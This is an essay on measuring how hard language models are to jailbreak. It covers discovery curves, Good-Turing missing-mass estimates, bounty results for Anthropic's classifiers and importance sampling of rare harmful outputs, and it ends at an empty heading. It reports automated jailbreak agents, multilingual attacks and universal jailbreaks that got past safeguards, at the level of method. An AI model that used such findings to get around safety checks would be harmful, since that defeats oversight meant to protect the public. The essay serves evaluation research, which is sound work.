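If a strong team eventually breaks almost every model, the time it needs is more informative than whether it succeeds. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives a range of about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

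A negative result means little unless the testers report how long they tried. If testers break a model at a constant average rate of once every five hours, a two-hour campaign will find nothing 67% of the time.

An attack that never succeeds shows that success would have taken longer than the attacker spent. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Similarly, when a medical trial ends, researchers know only that the surviving patients lived at least that long. Costs can be censored in the same way. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they can give only a lower limit for the two models they did not break.

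The Kaplan-Meier estimator combines successes and censored observations. At each time *k* when somebody succeeds, let *n*ₖ be the number of attacks still running just beforehand, and *d*ₖ the number that succeed. The estimated chance that an attack has still not succeeded by time *t* is the product

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ₖ / *n*ₖ), taken over all *k* up to *t*

and the discovery curve is 1 − *S*(*t*), the estimated chance of success by time *t*.

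Suppose ten people attack a model separately. One succeeds after 5 hours, two give up after 8, one succeeds after 10 and another after 20, and the other five stop without success after 30. The estimate is calculated in three steps:

- At 5 hours, one of ten succeeds, so *S* = 9/10 = 0.90.
- At 10 hours, one of the seven still trying succeeds, so *S* = 0.90 × 6/7 = 0.77.
- At 20 hours, one of the remaining six succeeds, so *S* = 0.77 × 5/6 = 0.64.

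The estimated chance of success within 20 hours is therefore 36%. Dividing three successes by ten attackers would give 30%, but that treats the two who gave up as if they had kept trying and failed. Leaving them out would give 38%, but that ignores the eight hours they spent. The estimator assumes the attackers who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who continued. If they gave up because they were making no progress, 36% is too high.

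### Discovery curves for AI agents

Talokar and colleagues applied this method to STING, their automated attacker, in February 2026. They measured time by the number of strategies tried and stopped at ten. They counted an attack as a success if the agent completed every step of the harmful plan. Every unsuccessful attack ran for the full ten strategies, so the Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of tasks on which STING had succeeded after each strategy. The table shows the final value of each curve. The last column counts a task as a success if STING succeeded in English or any of six other languages. They tested the other languages on only three of the models.

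| Agent's model | Success within ten strategies, English | No success (censored) | Success in at least one of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 15% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 32% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 56% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 71% | – |

The models ranked in much the same order however many strategies STING had tried. Talokar and colleagues summarise each model's curve by adding up its height after each strategy, which they call restricted mean jailbreak discovery. If two models both end at 60% after ten strategies, but one reaches 60% on the first and the other stays at 0% until the tenth, they score 6 and 0.6. A plain success rate would be 60% for both.

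The last column shows that a censored attack may still succeed later. GPT-5.1 withstood all ten strategies on 56% of tasks in English, but STING succeeded on about three in five of those tasks in another language. Talokar and colleagues found no consistent effect of language, so much of the increase may come from having up to 70 tries instead of ten.

### The Constitutional Classifiers programme

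Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show how a large negative result held up over time. These classifiers are models that screen users' messages and the main model's responses and block harmful material. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first large test in January 2025.

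Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. From usage logs and a survey, Sharma and colleagues estimated that these participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though self-reported hours may have inflated the estimate.

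Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across several reports.

This was a strong result, but it had several weaknesses. The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was too restrictive to release. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues excluded it because it relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had set the system up, not on a weakness in the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit either. Many of the best-scoring reports also exploited the grading method instead of the safeguards, which left less time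 to look for real gaps.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts on an unguarded model, much as CSET recommends. About 16% succeeded, compared with 0.5% against the full set of safeguards. The classifiers clearly made a large difference, but most of the prompts would have failed without any safeguards, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Counting failed prompts therefore greatly overstates how hard the test was.

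A public challenge followed in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days, nobody got past all eight levels. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have had a second negative result.

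The results of the two tests are consistent. With each participant as one trial, zero successes among 183 gives an upper confidence bound of 1.6% on the success rate. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, well below that bound. If the true rate had also been 0.3% in the first test, there would have been a 58% chance that all 183 participants failed. The comparison is rough because the questions and conditions differed. Anthropic notes that an automatic grader gave participants in the challenge faster feedback than a real attacker would get, and that the company did not repair weaknesses while the challenge was running.

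*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid people to attack four later test systems, each with eight target questions. An attack was "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Universal attacks found |
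|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal attacks on the earlier design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one on its successor took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours testing the production version and found their only high-risk attack after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust of the four versions.

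The production version may be better than the earlier design, but it also received the fewest attempts. If it had been no better, 198,000 attempts would have produced about one universal attack on average, and none 32% of the time. They would have produced at most one high-risk attack 12% of the time. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

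The two-stage classifier provided an accidental positive control. Paid participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal attack. Experts outside the bounty programme then found several, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. The bounty programme had missed a flaw, and Anthropic used the same method to test the production version.

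## When further testing finds nothing new

Many red-teaming campaigns find some failures and then only repeats. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated search attacked an AI agent and found four types of successful attack. Making the search five times larger raised the number of successes from 10 to 54, but they all belonged to the same four types. Whether these repeats are evidence against a fifth type depends on how often each type appeared and how the search chose its attacks.

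### The Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in testing. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate this kind of quantity while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The keys to the messages included three-letter groups from a codebook, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that the codebreakers had already seen. Good published the method in 1953.

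Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the estimate as a form of cross-validation. Take one failure out of a list of *n* and check whether any of the others is of the same kind. If none is, that failure would have been a discovery for someone who had seen only the others. Now do the same for every failure on the list. The ones that count as discoveries are exactly those whose kind appears once. If *f*₁ kinds appear once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

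*f*₁ / *n*

Suppose a red team has recorded 400 failures, and 12 kinds of failure appear only once. About 12/400, or 3%, of further failures should then be of a new kind.

The 3% is a share of failures, not of queries. If the 400 failures came from 100,000 randomly drawn queries, the model fails on 0.4% of queries, and 3% of 0.4% is 0.012%. At a million similar queries a day, the model would produce about 120 failures a day of kinds the red team has never seen, and fixing every known kind would not prevent them.

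The same counts can show how much further testing would find. If the team collects another *t* × *n* failures, the Good-Toulmin formula gives the expected number of new kinds as

*t f*₁ − *t*² *f*₂ + *t*³ *f*₃ − …

where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. Suppose that 12 kinds appeared once, 5 twice, 2 three times and the rest at least ten times. Another 200 failures (*t* = 0.5) should then reveal 6 − 1.25 + 0.25, or about five, new kinds. The formula becomes unreliable when *t* is greater than 1, so it cannot say much about a campaign several times longer than the one already completed.

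### How accurate the estimate is

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version of the codebreakers' problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

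1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / *n*)

For 400 failures and 95% confidence, this comes to about 26 percentage points. From its estimate of 3%, the red team can therefore conclude only that the true figure is below 29%. The bound must hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error is usually much smaller. For the 2,000 simulated messages, the bound allows an error of 11 points, and the observed difference was about one point.

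Small samples are a bigger problem because the estimate depends entirely on the kinds seen once. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three answers appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 20%, close to the 21% built into the example. But a fourth one-off answer would have raised the estimate to 27%. They propose moving an estimate towards 50% when the counts behind it are fragile, on the principle that an unreliable estimate should be less extreme.

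### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimate to judge what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet recorded. Marcel Böhme applied the idea to software in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as the discovery of species. The main application is fuzzing, which tests software with automatically generated inputs.

A fuzzing campaign often finds no bugs, which leaves no kinds of bug to count. Böhme instead counted the parts of the program that each input reaches. If inputs hardly ever reach new code, they should find new bugs even more rarely, since most new code contains no bug. The chance of reaching new code therefore serves as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

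This reasoning fails for a bug in code that the fuzzer has already run. *SWE-Test* (2026) describes how an AI agent found a sixteen-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, on a line that fuzzers had executed more than five million times. Those runs were good evidence that the same fuzzers would rarely trigger the flaw, but they revealed very little about what a different kind of search would find.

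The estimate can also be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a long, rarely visited branch. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have appeared in exactly one run, so the estimate is 4%. The 100th run enters the branch and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen in only one run jumps to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

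Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen in no other run. In the example, three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 3%. They tested this estimate on eight real programs with a fuzzer that drew its inputs independently. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes, whereas the ordinary Good-Turing estimate took nearly six hours. On the four programs where they checked, though, even the new estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times too high as an estimate of the chance of finding a new bug.

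### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

A fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer is likely to find next, but a developer about to release a product wants to know what users are likely to encounter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people trying out a product before release. Each report is a draw from the population of users, so a defect that many users encounter will appear in many reports.

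They call the result a conservative upper bound because some defects reported only once are not especially rare, and the formula treats them all as signs of unseen ones. But the bound holds only on average. Their simulation had 20 equally common bugs, with each user encountering one of them:

| User encounters | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
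|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.28% | 27.66% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.09% | 7.65% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples. The usual 95% upper confidence bound would be too low in at most 5% of samples.

The 89% in the last row offers little reassurance, because all 20 bugs had appeared in about 89% of those samples. With nothing left to discover, any estimate would have been high enough. When a bug was still missing, it accounted for 5% of encounters. To cover it, the estimate needed at least five bugs seen exactly once, and the average was 0.6. The estimate was therefore too low in almost every sample in which a bug remained.

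To apply the method to real reports, developers need a record of every encounter with a defect, because a list with one entry per defect would make each look as if it had appeared only once. They also need to include users who met no defect in *n*. Every user in the simulation meets a defect, but most real users don't, so if *n* includes only defect reports, the result is again a share of failures rather than of users.

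### When the search learns as it goes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and tries variations on it to improve the chance of reaching more new code.

Suppose a bug appears only after three unlikely steps, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. A random input would trigger it once in a billion tries. Once the fuzzer has saved an input that passes the first step, variations on that input need to pass only two more, so the chance rises to about one in a million. After the second step it is 1 in 1,000, a million times the original chance, even if the fuzzer has found no bugs so far.

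*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. Preliminary tests in 2018 had suggested that the standard estimates worked well even for a fuzzer that learns, but the 2021 paper found that they systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

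Correcting for the bias is hard. Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of estimator for fuzzers that learn, and Lee and Böhme later compared them on eight programs. One estimator, which counts only the one-off discoveries made since the fuzzer last saved a new input, was at least 100 times too low on every program and typically about 2,600 times too low. Another, which makes a separate estimate for each saved input and combines them, was typically about 70 times too high. Lee and Böhme's refinement of it reduced the overestimate to about 33 times. Overestimating is safer, since it leads to extra testing rather than false confidence.

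### A stopping rule based on the most probable unseen kind

A missing mass of 3% could consist of 300 kinds that each cause 1 in 10,000 failures, or of six kinds that each cause 1 in 200. A developer might accept the 300 very rare kinds but want to keep testing until the six more common ones appear.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, therefore set a limit on the probability of the most common kind not yet seen. Testers choose a threshold and stop when the limit falls below it. If there are *M* possible kinds, the simplest version of the limit after *n* observations is

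ln(*M*/α) / *n*

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With *M* equal to 1, this is the rule of three. A larger *M* allows for the fact that any one of many kinds might have escaped by chance.

With 50 possible kinds of failure and 400 recorded failures, the red team can be 95% confident that no unseen kind causes more than 1.7% of failures. Reducing this limit to 0.5% would take about 1,380 recorded failures. The number of possible kinds has little effect on the limit. If there were 5,000 kinds instead of 50, the limit after 400 failures would rise only to 2.9%.

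Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of possible kinds has no limit, no useful formula can depend on the sample size alone. They give another formula that uses how often each kind appeared.

Their approach is also less sensitive to false discoveries. A judge that occasionally flags harmless outputs tends to create spurious kinds of failure that appear only once. If six of the red team's 12 one-off kinds were such mistakes, the Good-Turing estimate should have been 6/394, or 1.5%, instead of 3%. When Colombi and colleagues added spurious rare categories to their data, their stopping rules remained stable, while rules based on the total share of observations already covered could stop too early or require far more sampling.

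A threshold on frequency does not account for severity. An unseen kind of failure that makes up 0.1% of all failures could be the most harmful one, so a developer might need a much lower threshold for some areas than for others.

### What transfers to language models

The mathematics works for language models as long as the observations are random draws and someone can tell when two are the same. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses it to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related formula to estimate how much a model knows, including how many mathematical theorems, beyond what it has already shown.

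Kinds of failure have no natural boundaries, so they are harder to count than species, which usually do have them. Two fraudulent emails could be one kind of failure or two. If the red team sorts its 400 failures into six broad threat categories, each with dozens of examples, no category appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. If the team instead treats every different wording as a separate kind, nearly all the failures are unique and the estimate is close to 100%.

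*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates the effect using recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity produced 14 categories, which grew to 44 when sensor tilt was added and 78 when intensity of movement was added too. Although the recordings were the same, the estimated share of situations with too few examples rose as the categories became finer. It reached about 95% with even finer categories.

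A red team can make its estimate meaningful by defining the categories of failure before testing and publishing them with the result. It could reasonably put two failures in the same category if one repair would stop both. The grouping would still depend on the repair, since retraining a model may remove several weaknesses that a filter would have to block separately.

Attackers also return to what works instead of sampling at random, which produces repeats even when other weaknesses exist. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured how varied an automated attacker's prompts for each harmful behaviour remained as it learned. In three runs, variety had fallen by 37% to 39% by the twelfth round, while the attacker still succeeded more often than at the start. Correcting for prompt length made the drop smaller. The experiment also ended when variety had fallen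 by a set amount, so the timing is weak evidence of how quickly other attackers would narrow their search.

The automated search with 54 successes shows how this can mislead. When its designers switched on a filter that blocked three of the four types of attack, the search produced up to 27 successes, all of the remaining type. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass would be zero, but the search built new attacks from earlier successes, so it would have favoured variations on that type whether or not other ways past the filter existed.

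### Estimates for red teams

There seems to be no published Good-Turing estimate of the failures that a red team has yet to find in a language model. *ASPIRE* (2026) comes closest, but it uses a different measure from ecology, the Gini-Simpson index, to describe how varied a set of successful attacks is. The index is based on the squared share of each category, so common categories dominate it. In a set of 400 failures, 12 kinds that each appeared once would change it by less than 0.0001. The index is useful for checking whether a search is stuck on a few easy attacks, but it gives almost no weight to the kinds of failure seen only once, which the Good-Turing estimate relies on.

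Other researchers report what their search found without estimating what it missed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the number of unique vulnerabilities found per unit of time and how many of six threat categories contained at least one vulnerability. *CART* (2026) describes a search that deliberately varies its later attacks and cautions that its results do not estimate failure rates in real use.

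Another way to estimate how many kinds of failure remain is to compare what two teams found, a method ecologists call capture-recapture. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so its 15 are presumably about half of all kinds, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a system that uses this method to judge how complete language models' security audits of web applications are. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently. If both rely on the same published attacks, their lists will overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

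Lee and Böhme's version of the Good-Turing estimate could also suit red teams if each campaign, rather than each run, counts as one trial. Separate campaigns can be close to independent, even when each one is adaptive. Suppose 30 people attack a model without sharing what they learn, and six of them each find at least one kind of failure that nobody else finds. The estimated chance that another such person would find something new is 6/30, or 20%, however much each attacker adapted. This estimate is rough because it uses only 30 campaigns, and it applies to people with similar skills, tools and time. The red team also has to record duplicate findings to calculate it, because a report that lists each vulnerability once does not show which ones only a single attacker found.

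## Measuring failures too rare to observe

If a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times, a test of 500 responses will probably find no failures. Testers can draw more responses, or they can alter a copy of the model so that it fails often, collect failures from the copy, and calculate how likely the original model was to write each one. This technique, importance sampling, has a long history in engineering and finance. It can measure much lower failure rates than plain sampling can, but it can also greatly underestimate them with no sign that anything is wrong.

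### How importance sampling works

The altered copy is called the proposal model, and the model under test is the target. The procedure has four steps:

- Sample responses to the prompt from the proposal model.
- Have the judge decide which of them are harmful.
- Divide each harmful response's probability under the target by its probability under the proposal model. The result is the response's weight.
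- Add up the weights and divide by the total number of samples, including the harmless ones.

Let *t*(*y*) be the probability that the target writes the response *y*, and *u*(*y*) the probability that the proposal model writes it. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the judge considers *y* harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from *n* samples is then

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*(*y*ᵢ) × *t*(*y*ᵢ) / *u*(*y*ᵢ)

The weighted estimate is correct on average because the weights cancel out the difference in how often the two models write each response. If the proposal model writes a response 1,000 times as often as the target does, each appearance in the sample counts for only a thousandth. This requires the proposal model to have some chance of writing every harmful response that the target could write.

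Testers give the target the finished response, without having it generate any text, and read off the probability it assigns to each token in turn. The weight is therefore a product of ratios, one for each token.

Suppose the target starts to comply with a request in 1 of 10,000 responses, the proposal model does so in 1 of 10, and the two are otherwise identical. Every harmful response then has a weight of 0.001. Among 500 samples from the proposal model, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The number of harmful responses typically varies by about 7, so the estimate is typically within about 13% of the true rate.

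If the testers had drawn the 500 responses from the target instead, they would have seen nothing harmful 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, they would have estimated a rate of at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 responses to be as precise.

A judge's false alarms are rarer in this kind of test, but each one distorts the estimate more. In the example, a refusal has a weight of about 1.1, because the proposal model refuses slightly less often than the target. If the judge wrongly flags 1 refusal in 10,000, about 96% of tests will contain no false alarm, but a single one would add 0.22 percentage points to the estimate, 22 times the true rate. It is therefore worth having a person read any flagged response with a large weight.

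### Estimates for harmful responses

An early application to language models was Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. Angell and colleagues instead keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often sampling produces a harmful response.

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by changing the target's internal activity so that it refused less often. A stronger change produces harmful responses more often, but those responses are less like the ones the target would write, so their weights vary more. They tried a range of settings on a tenth of the requests, including how much to blend the two models' probabilities and how early in the response to switch to the target. They then used the combination they expected to give the steadiest estimates for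 every request.

Angell and colleagues found that, on the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling test, estimates from 1,000 proposal samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain samples. For rates near 1 in 10,000, 500 proposal samples could be enough. They therefore report a 10- to 20-fold reduction in the number of samples needed. This reduction is much smaller than in the worked example, presumably because real harmful responses do not all have the same weight.

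The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). On 20 leading questions for each trait, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

Angell and colleagues could check an estimate only if the 10,000 plain samples included at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, only 56 requests met this condition. Even then the check could be rough, since one harmful response in 10,000 is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800.

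Much lower estimates have no such check. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, and one for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero. The true probability cannot be zero with untruncated sampling, so the zero presumably means that the proposal model produced no harmful response to that request. It sets no upper limit on how often the target model would produce one.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

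To test importance sampling on much rarer events, researchers need events whose true probability they can establish another way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mostly used the appearance of a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) in a short text. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token a probability, whether or not the token is then picked. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over many runs, gives an accurate estimate even if the token never appears in those runs, but no comparable shortcut exists for harmful responses.

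The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Some of the events were as rare as 1 in a billion. For each event, Yang and colleagues trained a separate proposal model by adjusting the weights of a copy of the target model. The training rewarded the copy for making the event more likely and penalised it for drifting from the original.

They counted an estimation method as accurate enough if 95% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, meeting this standard took about 1,100 samples from the proposal model, compared with 92 million plain samples. Even with training included, using the proposal model was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for these events at every level of accuracy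 they report.

For more common events, training can take as much compute as it saves. The table shows results for events in which GPT-2 Small writes three chosen words in a given order within ten tokens.

| True probability | Plain samples needed | Proposal samples needed | Efficiency gain, sampling only | Efficiency gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.02 times |
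| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113 times | 0.4 times |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 times | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

Angell and colleagues tested their method on failures with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, plain sampling would have taken less compute than training a proposal model for a single failure. Their method avoids that computation because it needs no training and uses one proposal model for all the requests.

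The gains were smaller for more complicated events and for the larger model. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest reduction in samples was 196-fold. At the same rarity and text length, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many proposal samples as GPT-2 Small. These results don't rule out large gains in measuring harmful behaviour in a frontier model, but nobody has yet shown such gains.

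### When the proposal model misses a route to harm

A model can produce a harmful response in many ways. For example, it might comply at once, or begin with a refusal and then give the information anyway. If the proposal model makes one of these ways much more common but rarely produces another, the estimate will usually leave out the second. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage.

Suppose the target in the worked example also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing and then complying. Its true failure rate is then 11 in 10,000. The proposal model still complies at once in 1 response in 10, but it refuses and then complies in only 1 response in a million. A test of 500 samples will again produce about 50 harmful responses, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, or about one eleventh of the true rate.

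The estimate is still correct on average, but only because about one test in 2,000 greatly overestimates the failure rate. In that test, the proposal model refuses and then complies in one of its 500 responses. That response has a weight of 0.001 / 0.000001, or 1,000, so it adds 1,000 / 500, or 200%, to the estimated failure rate, bringing it to over 200%.

In the other 1,999 tests, the results look reliable. All the harmful responses have the same weight, and the usual calculation gives a margin of error of about 13%. The true standard error is about 41 times the failure rate, but the usual calculation misses almost all of this error because it comes from a response that the testers have not seen. Another standard check is whether the weights of all the samples, harmful and harmless, average 1. Without the missing route they average about 0.999, and random variation of about 0.015 hides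 the difference.

Plain sampling would do better in this case because it finds each route as often as the target takes it. The chance of finding at least one harmful response would be 42% with 500 samples and 96% with 3,000.

Under-coverage also occurred in Yang and colleagues' experiments. When they penalised drift from the original model too weakly, the proposal model came to produce the event in only a few ways, and the estimates were far too low. Their full method adjusts the penalty according to how much the observed weights vary, but they acknowledge that these weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

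Mean squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, can reward estimates that are too low. For one token with a true probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates varied widely and were systematically too low, yet this event showed the largest improvement over plain sampling by that measure. This can happen because an underestimate can be wrong by at most 100% of the true value, while an overestimate has no such limit. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in orders of magnitude, which penalises an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high.

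Testers can guard against under-coverage by drawing some of their samples from the target itself. If half come from the target and the testers weight every sample against the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. This prevents absurd estimates, but if the proposal model neglects a route to harm, testers are still likely to find it only in the samples from the target. If none of 1,000 such samples is harmful, the guaranteed upper confidence bound is 0.6%, the same as from 500 samples drawn from the target alone. Lowering this bound would require proof that the proposal model makes every route to harm more common, including routes that nobody has thought of.

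### Access, fixed prompts and long runs

Importance sampling requires the target model's probabilities for every token of a response. A developer has these, and so does anyone who downloads an open model, but an outside red team testing a product over the internet usually doesn't. Angell and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights, because it changes the model's internal activity.

The estimate applies to one prompt, and even a reworded version of the same request can have a very different failure rate. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the formula to reasoning models and conversations, but they did not test either extension. The extension to conversations would also require a simulated user who behaves like real users.

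Long outputs are difficult because a sample's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights then typically vary by a factor of about 1.4 over 50 tokens, but about 150 over the 10,000 tokens of an agent run. In the longer case, a few samples with enormous weights would determine the estimate. Yang and colleagues motivate their work with agents that delete a database or leak data, but the longest texts they tested were 50 tokens.

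### Whether importance sampling extends the range of testing

Kaur's boundary of about 1 in 72,000, below which testing stops helping, assumes 100,000 independent plain trials. Importance sampling does not use plain trials, so it could in principle measure much lower rates with the same budget. Whether it helps depends on how failures are spread across prompts.

If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, 100,000 plain trials will find nothing 90% of the time. Importance sampling could detect the problem with the same number of samples, 1,000 on each of 100 prompts, provided the proposal model covers the main ways the failure can occur. But if 1 prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do, those 100 prompts will include none of the failing ones 90% of the time, while plain trials on 100,000 different prompts would almost certainly find one. Importance sampling therefore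 makes failures that are rare on every prompt easier to detect, but if it means testing fewer prompts, it can miss failures that are common on only a few.

The evidence on harmful behaviour does not yet extend below Kaur's boundary. Angell and colleagues verified estimates down to about 1 in 10,000, a rate that plain trials can test. Yang and colleagues estimated rates far below the boundary, but only for the appearance of words and, in some tests, profanity. Their method used 38,400 samples to train each of the main proposal models, so a budget of 100,000 samples would cover only two prompts.

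A low estimate is also harder to interpret than a series of plain trials with no failures, because its strength as evidence depends on the chance that the proposal model undersamples the route by which an unsafe model fails. If that chance is 10%, a low estimate can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of ten, however many samples the testers draw. Testers could estimate this chance using positive controls that fail in different ways, but neither paper did this for harmful behaviour.

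### Guaranteed lower bounds on harm

Some methods replace the estimate with a lower bound on the failure rate, which can be wrong only if the judge errs. They treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text so far. The model gives only one complete response each time it is sampled, so the probabilities of different complete responses can be added. If a search finds three harmful responses with probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, the model's failure rate on that prompt is at least 1.6%.

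Nazeri and colleagues use this to calculate a lower bound on harm. Their search favours branches that are probable and that produce internal activity in the model similar to that of known harmful responses. As soon as the judge classifies a partial response as harmful, the search adds the probability of the whole branch to the total. This total can never be higher than the true rate. A poor search misses more harmful branches and gives a lower total, which more searching can raise but not reduce.

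In one test on Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on the rate of harmful responses was about 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget produced no harmful responses, giving an upper confidence bound of 5.2%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere between two bounds that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For Phi-4, one lower bound was about 4 in 10³⁴. This shows that the harmful response is possible even when the software discards all but the ten most likely tokens at each step, but it is so improbable that a user is extremely unlikely ever to see it.

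Nazeri and colleagues describe their work as a route to safety certification. A lower bound on the probability of harm can establish that a prompt is dangerous, and the search also produces harmful responses that developers can use in training. But establishing that a prompt is safe requires an upper bound, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any failure rate.

### Guaranteed upper bounds on harm

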